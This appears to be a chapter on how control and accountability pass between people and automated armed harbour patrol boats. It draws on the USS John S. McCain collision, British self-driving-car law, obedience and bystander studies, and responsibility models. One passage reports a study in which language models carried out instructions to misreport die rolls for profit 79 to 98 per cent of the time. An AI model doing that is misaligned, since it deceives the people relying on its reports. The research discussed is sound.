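For aircraft with two pilots, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends a three-part spoken exchange. The pilot giving up the controls says "You have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the original words. This changes who flies but not who commands the aircraft, so an instructor who hands the controls to a student still answers for the flight. The exchange can be this short because both pilots see the same instruments and look out of the same windows. Lunn and Vass sit in different places, so if they copied the words without adding a briefing, whoever took control would miss most of the information a pilot in a shared cockpit can already see.

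On an American warship, the officer of the deck is in charge of the ship's safe navigation during a watch. The incoming officer studies the situation, hears a briefing from the officer on duty, and then says "I relieve you". The other replies "I stand relieved". With those words, the incoming officer takes on authority over the watch and accountability for what follows, although the captain still answers for the ship. An incoming officer who isn't satisfied with the briefing can decline to take over. The right to give steering orders, called the conn, can be transferred separately. Whoever takes it must announce it, so that the person at the wheel follows only one person's orders.

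With large uncrewed aircraft, one crew near the runway often handles take-off and landing, while another crew, perhaps on a different continent, flies the mission by satellite. Both crews have to compare their console settings before control moves, because the aircraft will respond to whatever the new console is set to. In 2006 an American border patrol drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze and he switched control to the one beside it without completing the checklist. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

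Close air support, in which aircraft attack an enemy near friendly troops, separates authority from control. The pilot controls the weapon throughout, but a trained controller, usually on the ground with the troops, authorises each attack on the ground commander's behalf. The controller says "cleared hot" after the pilot has read back the target's location and any restrictions. Under a looser arrangement, "cleared to engage" covers several attacks within stated limits, much like Pryce's authorisation for boats 4, 5 and 6.

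| Procedure | What changes who controls | What changes who authorises | What changes who answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange of flight controls | "I have the flight controls" | Nothing; the pilot in command keeps authority | The same words, for the handling of the aircraft only; the pilot in command still answers for the flight |
| Relief of a naval watch | "I relieve you", after which the helm obeys the new officer | The same words | The same words, for what follows on the watch; the captain still answers for the ship |
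| Transfer of an uncrewed aircraft | The new crew's console takes over the radio link | Nothing, unless the mission's orders provide for it | The new crew's acceptance, for flying the aircraft; the old crew still answers for what it passed on |
| Clearance in close air support | Nothing; the pilot keeps control | "Cleared hot" or "cleared to engage"; "abort" withdraws it | The clearance adds the controller; the pilot and the ground commander still answer for their own decisions |

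The harbour patrol needs parts of all four. When Vass accepts boat 4, she gets control of it but not the commander's authority to change its mode. Sorley gets that authority when he relieves Pryce, even though he never operates a console.

### How the steering of the USS John S. McCain changed hands

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the bow of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died in the collision. Control of the rudder had moved from one control station to the next without anyone on the bridge knowing, although nothing in the steering had broken.

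The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, released two months later, gives the sequence almost to the second. The helmsman steered and set the speed from a console on the bridge. Beside him was a second station, the lee helm, which could take over either task. At 04:36 the captain had ordered the steering into a mode called backup manual. In that mode, the report explains, "the offer of control existed at all the other control stations", including aft steering, an emergency post near the stern. One sailor at any of those stations could therefore take control from a menu at any time. Soule, who discusses the accident investigation on a personal website, adds that the station that had control did not have to do or acknowledge anything for this to happen.

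At 05:19 the captain saw the helmsman struggling to hold the course against a current while also adjusting the speed. He ordered the crew to move the speed controls to the lee helm and leave the steering with the helmsman. Nobody had discussed such a split at the briefing the day before. At 05:20:39 the steering moved to the lee helm as well. It remains unclear who moved it. According to Soule, the lee helmsman and a supervisor both said they had been moving the speed controls.

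The transfer brought the rudder back to the centre. The helmsman had been holding it one to four degrees to the right, so the ship began to drift left, towards the tanker. He found that he couldn't steer and reported it. The others believed him and assumed the machinery had failed. An officer ordered a switch to the standby steering units, the crew lit the signal for a ship that can't manoeuvre, and sailors hurried to aft steering. These were sensible responses to a breakdown, but no one asked which station had control.

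The speed controls caused further confusion. The lee helm took control of the two propeller shafts one at a time, about 75 seconds apart, and did not link them. When the captain ordered ten knots, only the left shaft slowed. The right shaft kept its speed for more than a minute, which pushed the bow further left. The second-in-command noticed that the ship was not slowing enough, and the captain ordered five knots. By then the captain was giving the manoeuvring orders himself, without the announcement that Navy procedures required.

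Aft steering took control at 05:23:01, the helm took it back at 05:23:16, and aft steering took it again at 05:23:27. The sailor in aft steering had not first checked the rudder order on his console, which was 33 degrees left. This sharpened the turn shortly before the collision. The ship was almost steady by 05:23:44, but the tanker hit it fourteen seconds later. The Navy's report calls the last takeover the fifth transfer of steering, but its timeline lists only four.

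The tanker's bow tore a hole 28 feet across. All ten of the dead were in a sleeping compartment below the waterline, which probably flooded in less than a minute. Twelve sailors had been inside, and two got out. Another 48 people were injured.

The captain pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, Professional Mariner reported. The Navy's report calls a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship, in the sense of accountability, "absolute", but adds that no single person bears all of it for this collision. Against the advice of three of his officers, the captain had also delayed posting the larger, more specialised team that the Navy uses in narrow channels.

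The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates accidents, gives the probable cause in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. According to its detailed conclusions, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. The lee helmsman in particular was acutely tired. The crew could have restored the steering, and probably prevented the collision, by pressing an override button at the console, but nobody did.

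The training failures extended to senior officers. Several of the sailors who handled the steering were on loan from another ship with different controls. The most senior officer responsible for training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between consoles. In a separate summary, the US Navy concluded that nobody on the bridge team, including the captain and his second-in-command, had been properly trained to use the console during a loss of steering. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporting for ProPublica, describe a helmsman who had never seen the sea before he joined the Navy and was steering the destroyer four months later. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls.

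For the harbour boats, the obvious precaution is to require an action at both consoles before control of a boat transfers. That rule would have stopped the McCain's first transfer. But Vass also needs a way to take control of boat 4 if Lunn collapses. The navy could give each station a separate, covered key that takes control of a boat without any action at the other station and sounds an alarm at both.

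Operators should use the emergency override key before they try to diagnose a problem with a handover. Marine Link describes a 2023 accident in which a ship's rudder swung hard to the left just after the crew moved the steering from one bridge station to another. The chief officer pressed the ordinary transfer button several more times. About a minute passed before the master used the emergency override, which worked, but too late to keep the ship from hitting a moored vessel.

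### When the machine asks a person to take over

Boat 4 might also send an operator a request to steer because its radar shows a craft that its cameras can't find. The request doesn't transfer accountability, since a machine is never accountable. Lunn is already accountable for supervising the boat, and if he takes over steering, he is also accountable for how he steers.

How long Lunn needs to take over depends mostly on how quickly he can understand the situation. He can put his hand on the controls in a second or two, but he then has to find out where the boat is heading, what is near it and why the software stopped steering. On the McCain, almost three minutes passed between the report of lost steering and the collision, and in that time a full bridge team failed to discover that steering control was at the next station. That crew was tired and badly trained, so the case doesn't show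 how long a good crew needs, but it is still a reason not to base the warning time on how quickly an operator can reach the controls.

A person who has control without understanding the situation can do more harm than if they had no control. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a helmsman on a ship taking on supplies at sea, close beside another vessel. The helmsman saw abnormal compass readings and applied up to 20 degrees of left rudder to counter what looked like a turn towards that vessel. The ship's stern then swung rapidly towards the other vessel, and the captain ordered an emergency breakaway.

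The time Lunn needs to take over also depends on what he was doing beforehand. If he has watched boat 4 for the past hour, he may only need a glance. If he has been busy with boat 6, he has to work out boat 4's situation from scratch while still watching boat 6. Software also tends to request operator help when conditions are bad, so the tests should measure operators on foggy nights with three boats to watch.

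Even if Lunn had only a few seconds to respond, he can fairly be held accountable for having turned the alarm down or for ignoring it, but not for a judgement that nobody could have made in that time. A practical test is whether a trained, rested operator at the same console, with the same boats to watch, would usually have got it right. If most would have failed, the inquiry should look at the conditions instead.

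Soldiers often have to decide in seconds and still answer for what they do, but nobody sets how much time a soldier has when he meets an enemy at a street corner. Here, somebody at a desk chose ten seconds and could have chosen thirty, or could have had the boat hold its fire until a person was ready. An operator who knew the test results and had a real chance to refuse the post has less reason to complain, but few petty officers will have known the results or had that chance.

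### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Britain has attached criminal liability to a request of this kind. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) covers, among other vehicles, cars that drive themselves for part of a journey with a person ready in the driving seat. While the automatic feature is on, that person is the "user-in-charge", who could control the car but isn't doing so. In the same Act, *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) gives the user-in-charge immunity from criminal liability for the way the car drives. It doesn't cover the person's own condition, such as being drunk, or unpaid tolls.

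When the car needs the person back, it issues a "transition demand", a demand to take control by the end of a set period. If ministers require a car to be able to do this, they must also set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be in charge, including a person with a disability, can perceive the demand
- the period is long enough to prepare and to take control
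- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives a further alert when the period ends
- the car deals safely with a person who hasn't taken over by then

The immunity ends when the period ends, even if the person has done nothing. Someone who takes the wheel earlier becomes an ordinary driver, but remains protected if an offence results from something the car did before, as long as their own driving since then was careful and competent. If the person never responds and the car fails to deal with that safely, the person remains immune for any resulting offence. A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat keeps the role until someone else takes it on or takes control, or the feature is switched off.

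The rules on evidence are less favourable to the driver. A person who claims the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no valid demand had expired. If they argue instead that the car mishandled their failure to respond, they need only enough evidence to raise the point, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. Most of the relevant data will come from the car, and an operator at a naval console would similarly depend on the navy's logs. A navy that copies the rule should therefore give operators access to those logs.

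The Act doesn't set the length of the period. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence by the Department for Transport, cites an international regulation on automated lane keeping that requires at least ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop if nobody has responded. The department also asks for evidence on how well drivers resume control, so it evidently considers the question open. The boats' warning also lasts ten seconds, but the boat fires if nobody responds in that time.

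That is the main reason the British rule can't simply be applied at sea. Ending a driver's immunity after a set time is fair partly because the car has to remain safe if the driver fails to take over. Boat 4 could meet the same condition by locking its gun, but a locked gun protects nobody from an attack craft. A defensive gun facing a missile has no safe equivalent of stopping the car.

A navy could immediately copy one good requirement in the Act. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person with general responsibility for keeping it up to the legal standard, and a public register must name that entity. So when the person in the seat is immune, an inquiry into responsibility can still start with a named company or person. How well this works is unknown, since the law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*,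 expects full implementation only in the second half of 2027.

### Nineteen seconds on the harbour patrol

At ten past two, Lunn offers Vass boat 4, which is in supervised mode, and briefs her while she is still busy with boat 2. Nine seconds later the software labels an approaching trawler as an attack craft, and the ten-second warning starts on Lunn's screen. At fourteen seconds Vass says "I have boat 4" and presses "accept", which moves the warning and the stop button to her console. Nobody presses stop, and at nineteen seconds the boat fires and kills a fisherman.

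The navy could keep its present acceptance rule or replace it with a clock rule modelled on the British Act. Under the clock rule, the receiving operator becomes accountable for supervision when she accepts the offer or ten seconds after it is made, whichever comes first.

| Seconds | Event | Who can press stop | Who answers under the acceptance rule | Who answers under the clock rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
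| 0 | Lunn offers boat 4 | Lunn | Lunn | Lunn |
| 9 | The trawler appears and the warning starts | Lunn | Lunn | Lunn |
| 10 | Ten seconds have passed since the offer | Lunn | Lunn | Vass |
| 14 | Vass accepts | Vass | Vass | Vass |
| 19 | The boat fires | Nobody, once it has fired | Vass | Vass |

Both rules put Vass in charge when the gun fires, but they differ on who is accountable before she accepts control. Under the acceptance rule, Lunn has to explain why he didn't press the stop button in front of him during five seconds of the warning. He may have assumed that she was about to take the boat, which would be understandable but still wrong. Under the clock rule, he answers for only the first of those seconds, and Vass answers for the other four, when she had neither the warning nor the button.

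The clock rule is a bad one here because it makes Vass accountable for a boat she can't control, even if she never heard the offer. It also can't remove Lunn's duty under the law of war to suspend a mistaken attack while only he can stop the boat. In a car, the clock prevents a driver from keeping the immunity by ignoring the demand. That problem doesn't arise between two operators, because Lunn remains accountable while he waits and can call Pryce if Vass doesn't reply.

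Even the acceptance rule is harsh on Vass, because the handover came halfway through a ten-second warning and left her five seconds with a boat she had not been watching. If the navy's tests showed that an operator needs eight seconds to read a warning and check the camera, neither operator had enough time, and the people who allowed handovers during a warning bear more responsibility than either of them.

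To fix this, Pryce should make a warning cancel any open offer. The "accept" key would stop working at nine seconds, and both consoles would show that Lunn still has boat 4. He would have the full ten seconds and be accountable for how he used them. Pryce should also forbid routine handovers while any craft is close, because the NTSB found that changing the McCain's controls near other ships had raised the risk of an accident. If Lunn saw a faint contact before he made the offer and left it out of the briefing, he remains accountable for that omission after the handover, whichever of these rules applies.

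This repair fails if Lunn is offering the boat because he is ill or his station is filling with smoke. The consoles could have an urgent offer for such cases, which locks the gun until Vass has accepted and had time to look. An attack craft at 30 knots covers about 215 metres in fourteen seconds, so the lock could leave the tanker less protected. Pryce has to decide before the patrol whether to accept that risk, and she is accountable for the decision.

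## How responsibility becomes diffused among people and machines

If a warning cancels every open offer, Lunn knows that boat 4 is his for the full ten seconds. He may still let them run out because he half expects Vass, Pryce or the software to catch a mistake. This is one form of diffusion of responsibility. The phrase covers three separate problems: people feel less responsible for an outcome, have less influence on it, or are harder to hold to account for it.

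Suppose the boat fires and kills a fisherman. Lunn may feel that the software chose the target, since it labelled the trawler. He may also have had little influence, if operators accept the label so often that the boat would have done much the same without an operator. An inquiry may struggle to hold anyone accountable, because the designer, the planner, the software officer and Lunn each did something that seems too small to explain a death.

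These problems can occur separately. An operator can feel guilty for years about a death she could not have prevented. The designer who chose the ten-second limit influenced every attack but may never think about it. A navy therefore has to check which problem it has. Asking operators how responsible they feel does not show how often they change what a boat does, and a faultless accountability record can list people who believe they decide nothing.

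### Other people within earshot

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had New York University students sit in separate rooms and talk over an intercom. One voice, a recording, began to stammer and choke in what sounded like a severe seizure. Of the 13 students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 per cent of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent of the 13 who thought four others were. The students who did not go for help were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

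The students could not tell what the others were doing, and two operators on opposite sides of a harbour are in the same position. If five listeners each have a 31 per cent chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is about 84 per cent. That is almost the same as when there was only one listener, so the four extra people would have made almost no difference to the victim's safety. A navy that posts a second operator to watch the same boat may likewise gain much less than it expects.

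People in the street are often more likely to help than the students on the intercom were. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. Help was more likely when more bystanders were present. Unlike the students, these bystanders could see each other and could see that nobody had acted yet.

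People can also feel less control over the results of their own actions when someone else could have acted instead. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Self-Serving Bias*, used a game in which a marble rolls down a slope and the player loses points unless someone stops it in time. In some rounds a second player could also stop it. Players reported less control over the result in those rounds, even when they had stopped the marble themselves. *Losing Control in Social Situations*, a follow-up using a growing balloon, found the same pattern. Players felt less control when they lost more points, and having a co-player reduced that feeling further, regardless of the size of the loss.

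That last detail is evidence against the explanation that people push the blame for bad results onto their partner. If they did, having a partner should matter most after heavy losses. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* reports similar evidence. Its 40 participants claimed more responsibility for good results than for bad ones, but the difference was no larger in pairs or groups than when they played alone. The feeling of responsibility seems to weaken while people are acting, before there is a bad result to excuse. Lunn may therefore feel less in charge of boat 4 merely because Vass could take it over, even if he is honest about his mistakes afterwards.

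### Giving an order, passing it on and obeying it

An order also brings a second person into a decision, but the two people have different roles. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested 36 women in groups of three. Each woman played the commander, the agent and the "victim" in turn. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents. In one condition, the agent decided for herself while the commander watched. In the other, the commander stood beside her and told her each time whether to press the shock key, and each shock earned both of them five cents.

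In a second experiment, with 33 women, the commander sent her orders from a keyboard. In an added condition, the agent was free to ignore them. Afterwards the participants rated how responsible they had felt, from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Role | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent who chooses freely | 89% | 83% |
| Agent who must obey | 41% | 37% |
| Commander whose orders the agent must obey | 81.5% | 90% |
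| Commander whose orders the agent may ignore | Not tested | 42% |

By these ratings, obeying an order roughly halves a person's feeling of responsibility, while someone who gives a binding order feels about as responsible as someone who acts alone. That would be reassuring for a chain of command, because someone in it would always feel responsible.

An indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of what happens, gave a less encouraging result. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to judge such delays as shorter when they caused the tone by a voluntary action, so psychologists treat a short estimate as a sign of a strong sense of agency. In the first experiment, agents' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed orders. By this measure, commanders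 felt no more agency when they ordered a shock than when they only watched, with average estimates of 477 and 475 milliseconds.

Caspar and colleagues suspect that the commanders rated themselves as responsible because they knew they ought to feel that way. That is plausible, but the time measure is also open to doubt. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, found a similar shortening in people who only watched a virtual hand press a button, which suggests that the measure may reflect a belief about cause and effect instead of a sense of authorship. The finding about obedience is safer than the one about commanders because both the ratings and the time estimates support it.

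Someone who only relays an order may feel no more involved than the person who gave it. In a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Caspar and colleagues describe, another person delivered the punishment, and the share of participants who went along to the end rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared people who gave an order, passed one on or delivered the shock. Brain regions linked to empathy responded less to the victim's pain in those who gave or relayed the order than in those who delivered the shock. Commanders and intermediaries did not differ in their sense of agency, whether a human or a robot carried out the order. These results suggest that, on the harbour patrol, the staff officer who forwards a target list would feel about as involved as the commander who wanted it.

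In the first experiment, the victim always knew who had chosen, and participants gave slightly more shocks as commanders (32 out of 60) than as agents (29). In the second, the victim could not see the commander's message, and free agents gave more shocks (36) than commanders (31). Caspar and colleagues suggest that the agents hid behind orders that the victim could not check. They did not predict the reversal, and the experiments differed in other ways, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, a log that shows who decided would change how people behave during a patrol as well as help an inquiry afterward.

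### Cadets, officers and privates

Students who obey orders for an afternoon may not be representative of people who do so for a living. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students in a similar task, in which an experimenter gave the orders. The civilians' time estimates showed the usual loss of agency under orders, but the cadets' did not, because their sense of agency was already lower when they were free to choose. It made no difference whether the orders came from an officer or a civilian.

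A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Like the civilian students, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Privates and junior cadets showed no such difference. The seniors' sense of agency was stronger than the other groups' when choosing freely, but the three groups' estimates did not differ significantly under orders, so the study does not prove that officer training protects people against the effect of orders.

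Recordings of brain activity were more encouraging. Under orders, the seniors showed a stronger electrical response to the tone than the other two groups did. This response indicates how fully the brain processes the result of an action, but the finding is far from showing that an officer feels accountable for a death.

These studies compare different people at different career stages rather than following the same people over time, so they cannot prove that training caused the differences. Caspar and colleagues checked one rival explanation, that cadets with a weak sense of agency drop out before becoming seniors, but found that the junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. The harbour navy should worry most about the result for privates, because Lunn and Vass are petty officers who carry out plans that other people wrote, and the commander needs them to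 act on their own judgement within ten seconds.

### Taking advice from AI and giving it instructions

Ethicists disagree about the effects of sharing decisions with software. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes optimists who expect tools that identify objects to reduce mistakes and civilian deaths, and pessimists who fear the same tools will weaken soldiers' moral self-restraint.

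Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. The cadets made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI adviser, and with a conservative one. The advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases. They also reported feeling less responsible with either adviser, even the conservative one, than without AI. Their sense of agency, measured indirectly, was stronger in difficult cases. This suggests that people can still feel that hard decisions are their own, but the study does not show whether that feeling would last through months of routine warnings.

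People also follow advice that contains no information, and such advice can make an operator more confident in a decision. In the two experiments of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants sorted ambiguous images into enemies and civilians, heard whether an artificial agent agreed, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The agent's answers were random, yet participants showed a strong tendency to defer to it and were more confident when it agreed with them.

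Machines influence their users, but people also choose what to ask of machines. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Nobody checked the rolls. In the first experiment, with 597 participants, some people reported their own rolls and the rest instructed a machine to report for them.

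| How the person reported the rolls | Honest participants |
| --- | --- |
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants decide whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The dial let people obtain false reports without telling the machine to lie. A commander who gives a boat the goal "protect the tanker at any cost" can similarly avoid knowing what she has asked for, which is much harder if she must list the craft the boat may attack. But some participants were dishonest even when they had to spell out every rule, so explicit instructions reduce the temptation without removing it.

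Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for a human or for a language model. They found no evidence that people requested more cheating from the machine. Many human agents reported honestly when told to cheat fully, even though they lost money by it. But three of the four language models complied 98 per cent of the time, and the fourth 79 per cent. An explicit ban at the end of the instructions reduced the models' cheating the most. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

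Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and the refusals in this experiment show why that duty matters. A machine in the same position refuses only if somebody designed it to, so replacing a subordinate with software can remove a check that diagrams of the chain of command never showed.

People who share a decision with AI may also behave more selfishly. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who divided money with a stranger gave away less if they involved an AI. Those who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it, but it is unclear whether this belief leads people to involve the AI or serves as an excuse for doing so.

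### What a laboratory leaves out

None of these participants could kill anyone. The shocks were painful, but the participants had agreed to them, and each woman in the 2018 study knew she would take her turn as victim. Caspar and colleagues concede that taking turns may itself have spread the sense of responsibility. They also call the orders "coercive" only by convention, since researchers cannot ethically force or threaten anyone into hurting another person. Sailors, by contrast, may face a court martial if they refuse an order, and may be afraid, exhausted or grieving for a friend when they obey one.

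The simulated drone attacks resemble combat more in their subject than in the decisions they require. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations* gave each participant twelve decisions and was not designed to reproduce how forces identify targets. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, criticises earlier research for using brief encounters and dilemmas with only two options. At sea, Lunn could slow a boat, switch on its searchlight, use the loudspeaker or call Pryce, and any of these might spare him the choice between firing and holding fire.

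Combat also contains things that could strengthen a person's sense of responsibility, such as loyalty to a crew, rules of engagement, and the knowledge that someone will examine the log. The effect in combat could therefore be larger or smaller than in the experiments. The experiments justify expecting the feeling to weaken when operators obey, share a task or follow a machine, but they are not a basis for estimating by how much, so patrol orders should not put a figure on how responsible an operator feels.

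### The ResQu model

How much difference a person makes is a separate matter, and it can be calculated. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's influence on the outcome, which they call causal responsibility. They use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Its basic quantity is entropy, written H. A result that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

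Let Z stand for whether a weapon attacks an object it has detected, and Y for the machine's label, "target" or "not a target". The operator's share is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the attack before the label is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. In the model, only the operator can cause this remaining uncertainty, so H(Z | Y) / H(Z) is the share of the outcome that the machine's label cannot account for. The general formula takes into account everything the machine has measured, analysed and selected, but for this kind of weapon the label is enough.

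Suppose that the software labels half of all craft as targets, and that the operator departs from the label in 2 per cent of cases, equally often for each label. The boats then attack half of the craft, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(Z | Y) = −0.02 × log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14

The operator's share is therefore about 14 per cent. If she departs from the label in 20 per cent of cases, her share is about 72 per cent. The share rises faster than the rate of departures because rare departures are hard to predict and so add a lot of uncertainty.

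In a quiet harbour, the software might label only one craft in ten as a target. If the operator still departs from 2 per cent of labels of each kind, H(Z) falls to about 0.52 bits and her share rises to 27 per cent. Two navies with equally obedient operators could therefore report quite different shares.

Douer and Meyer also calculate the share of responsibility for an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is and weighs its label against her own observations. Her share depends mostly on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. In their example, it falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good at this as she is, and close to zero when it is more than three times as good. If the two are equally good, her share is between 40 and 80 per cent. It is higher when both are poor, because a poor machine's label gives her little reason to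 change her mind.

The operator's share of responsibility also depends on whether she and the designer have the same values. If she dreads killing a fisherman far more than the designer did, she will distrust the label even of a much better machine, and her share can rise from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

In this model, an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only stop it may have the same share of responsibility. That undermines the common belief that approval mode always gives people more control than supervised mode. But this result depends on leaving out time, which an operator with a ten-second warning lacks. The model also assumes that the operator is rational, that she and the machine rely on unrelated information, and that neither changes. If Vass sees only the camera picture that the software has already analysed, her real share is probably smaller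 than the model predicts.

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments, which they report in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). Participants sorted items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted shares correlated strongly with the participants' actual influence, and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were bad at the task and had an excellent system. They overruled it more often than they should have and took on more responsibility than was good for the result. The experiments used simple, repeated classifications with no enemy and little at stake, so they support the formula for such tasks but don't show whether it holds in combat.

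### Why influence is not blame

The formula produces some odd results if one reads it as a measure of blame. With the labels evenly split, they are as follows.

| How often the operator departs from the label | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 0% |
| 2% of cases | 14% |
| 20% of cases | 72% |
| 50% of cases, by tossing a coin | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

An operator who tosses a coin gets the highest possible share of responsibility. One who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets none, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her action. The share is also zero for an operator who carefully checks every recommendation and finds it correct, and for one who approves every recommendation without checking, although an inquiry would treat these two very differently.

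The share is also an average over many decisions, while an inquiry concerns one. Lunn may agree with the label 98 times in 100 and still have been the only person who could have saved the fisherman. Douer and Meyer contrast their measure with an older one, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, that is used to assess a single past event. Under the older measure, a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that person's action.

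Suppose two operators can each stop a boat from firing, and both stay silent. Either could have prevented the shot alone, so N is 0 and each scores 1. If instead the boat needed only one approval and both operators approved, one approval would have to be removed before the other made a difference, so N is 1 and each scores a half. A second person therefore does not always reduce the first person's influence, and two people who both failed to press stop cannot each claim to be only half responsible.

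Accountability depends mostly on things that even perfect knowledge of influence would leave out, such as who had the duty, what they knew and what they had the authority to do. The formula omits Pryce, who chose the mode, and the people who built and tested the software. If an operator's share is 14 per cent, an inquiry has to look for responsibility for the other 86 per cent among the people who decided how the machine would behave, because the machine cannot answer for it.

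The model is most useful before anyone is harmed. If trials show that operators almost never change the outcome, the navy should stop counting them as a safeguard, or find out whether they would notice a false label. Douer and Meyer warn against keeping people in the loop merely to satisfy a rule. People kept there for that reason appear in the accountability record but don't protect anyone.

### Four barriers to accountability

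In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that make it harder to hold people to account when computers are used. All four can exist even when everyone involved feels fully responsible.

The best-known way responsibility becomes diffused is the problem of many hands, a term from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to a result, there may be no one who both caused it and was at fault in the way blame usually requires. For example, a fisherman's death may result from a chart drawn slightly carelessly, a slightly incomplete test report and a slightly slow reaction, none of which would have killed him alone. It would be unjust to blame one person for all of these faults, but each person can still answer for their own part.

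Bugs are another barrier to accountability because programmers rightly regard some as inevitable, which makes it easy to dismiss any particular bug as bad luck. Nissenbaum objects that this inevitability doesn't excuse anyone for a bug that a reasonable test would have caught. If Rask's report covered no small trawlers, saying "the software had a bug" describes what happened but doesn't explain why nobody checked.

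People also use the computer as a scapegoat. It was closest to the harm and did something that looks like deciding, so people blame it and stop asking who was responsible. States have ruled out blaming the computer where weapons are involved, but people still do it in everyday language when they report that "the system misidentified the vessel" and name nobody.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim the rights of ownership over a program, including the right to keep its workings secret, but use their licences to disclaim liability for damage it may do. A navy that buys on such terms may be unable to inspect the code that misidentified the trawler or make its author explain it. This is the easiest barrier for a navy to remove, because it can refuse to buy software on those terms.

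Nissenbaum cared about these barriers because she saw accountability as "a powerful tool for motivating better practices", a line Devitt (2022) quotes in a chapter on human-AI military teams. A designer who knows that nobody will ask about the ten seconds has less reason to test them.

A large organisation can make the problem worse by looking for individuals to blame. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from civilian deaths that rules, procedures and training make likely, and from deaths that a force foresees and accepts as militarily necessary. Crawford argues that armed forces tend to explain disproportionate civilian harm by pointing to a few bad soldiers, and she would hold the organisation itself morally responsible. Critics reply, correctly, that an organisation cannot feel guilt, but it can pay compensation and rewrite a procedure,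 which no petty officer can do. The organisation should be held accountable as well as the people who wrote the procedure.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

When responsibility is spread too thinly, the blame may also fall on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, despite having had limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from histories of accidents, including Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447.

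Several things push blame towards Vass, the operator. Her action or silence comes last, and the console logs it to a fraction of a second, whereas the design decision was made years earlier and is recorded in a contractor's files. The rules may also state that she was in charge. Diffusion and the crumple zone can therefore occur in the same case, with nobody feeling responsible for stopping the shot beforehand and everyone agreeing afterwards that it was Vass's responsibility.

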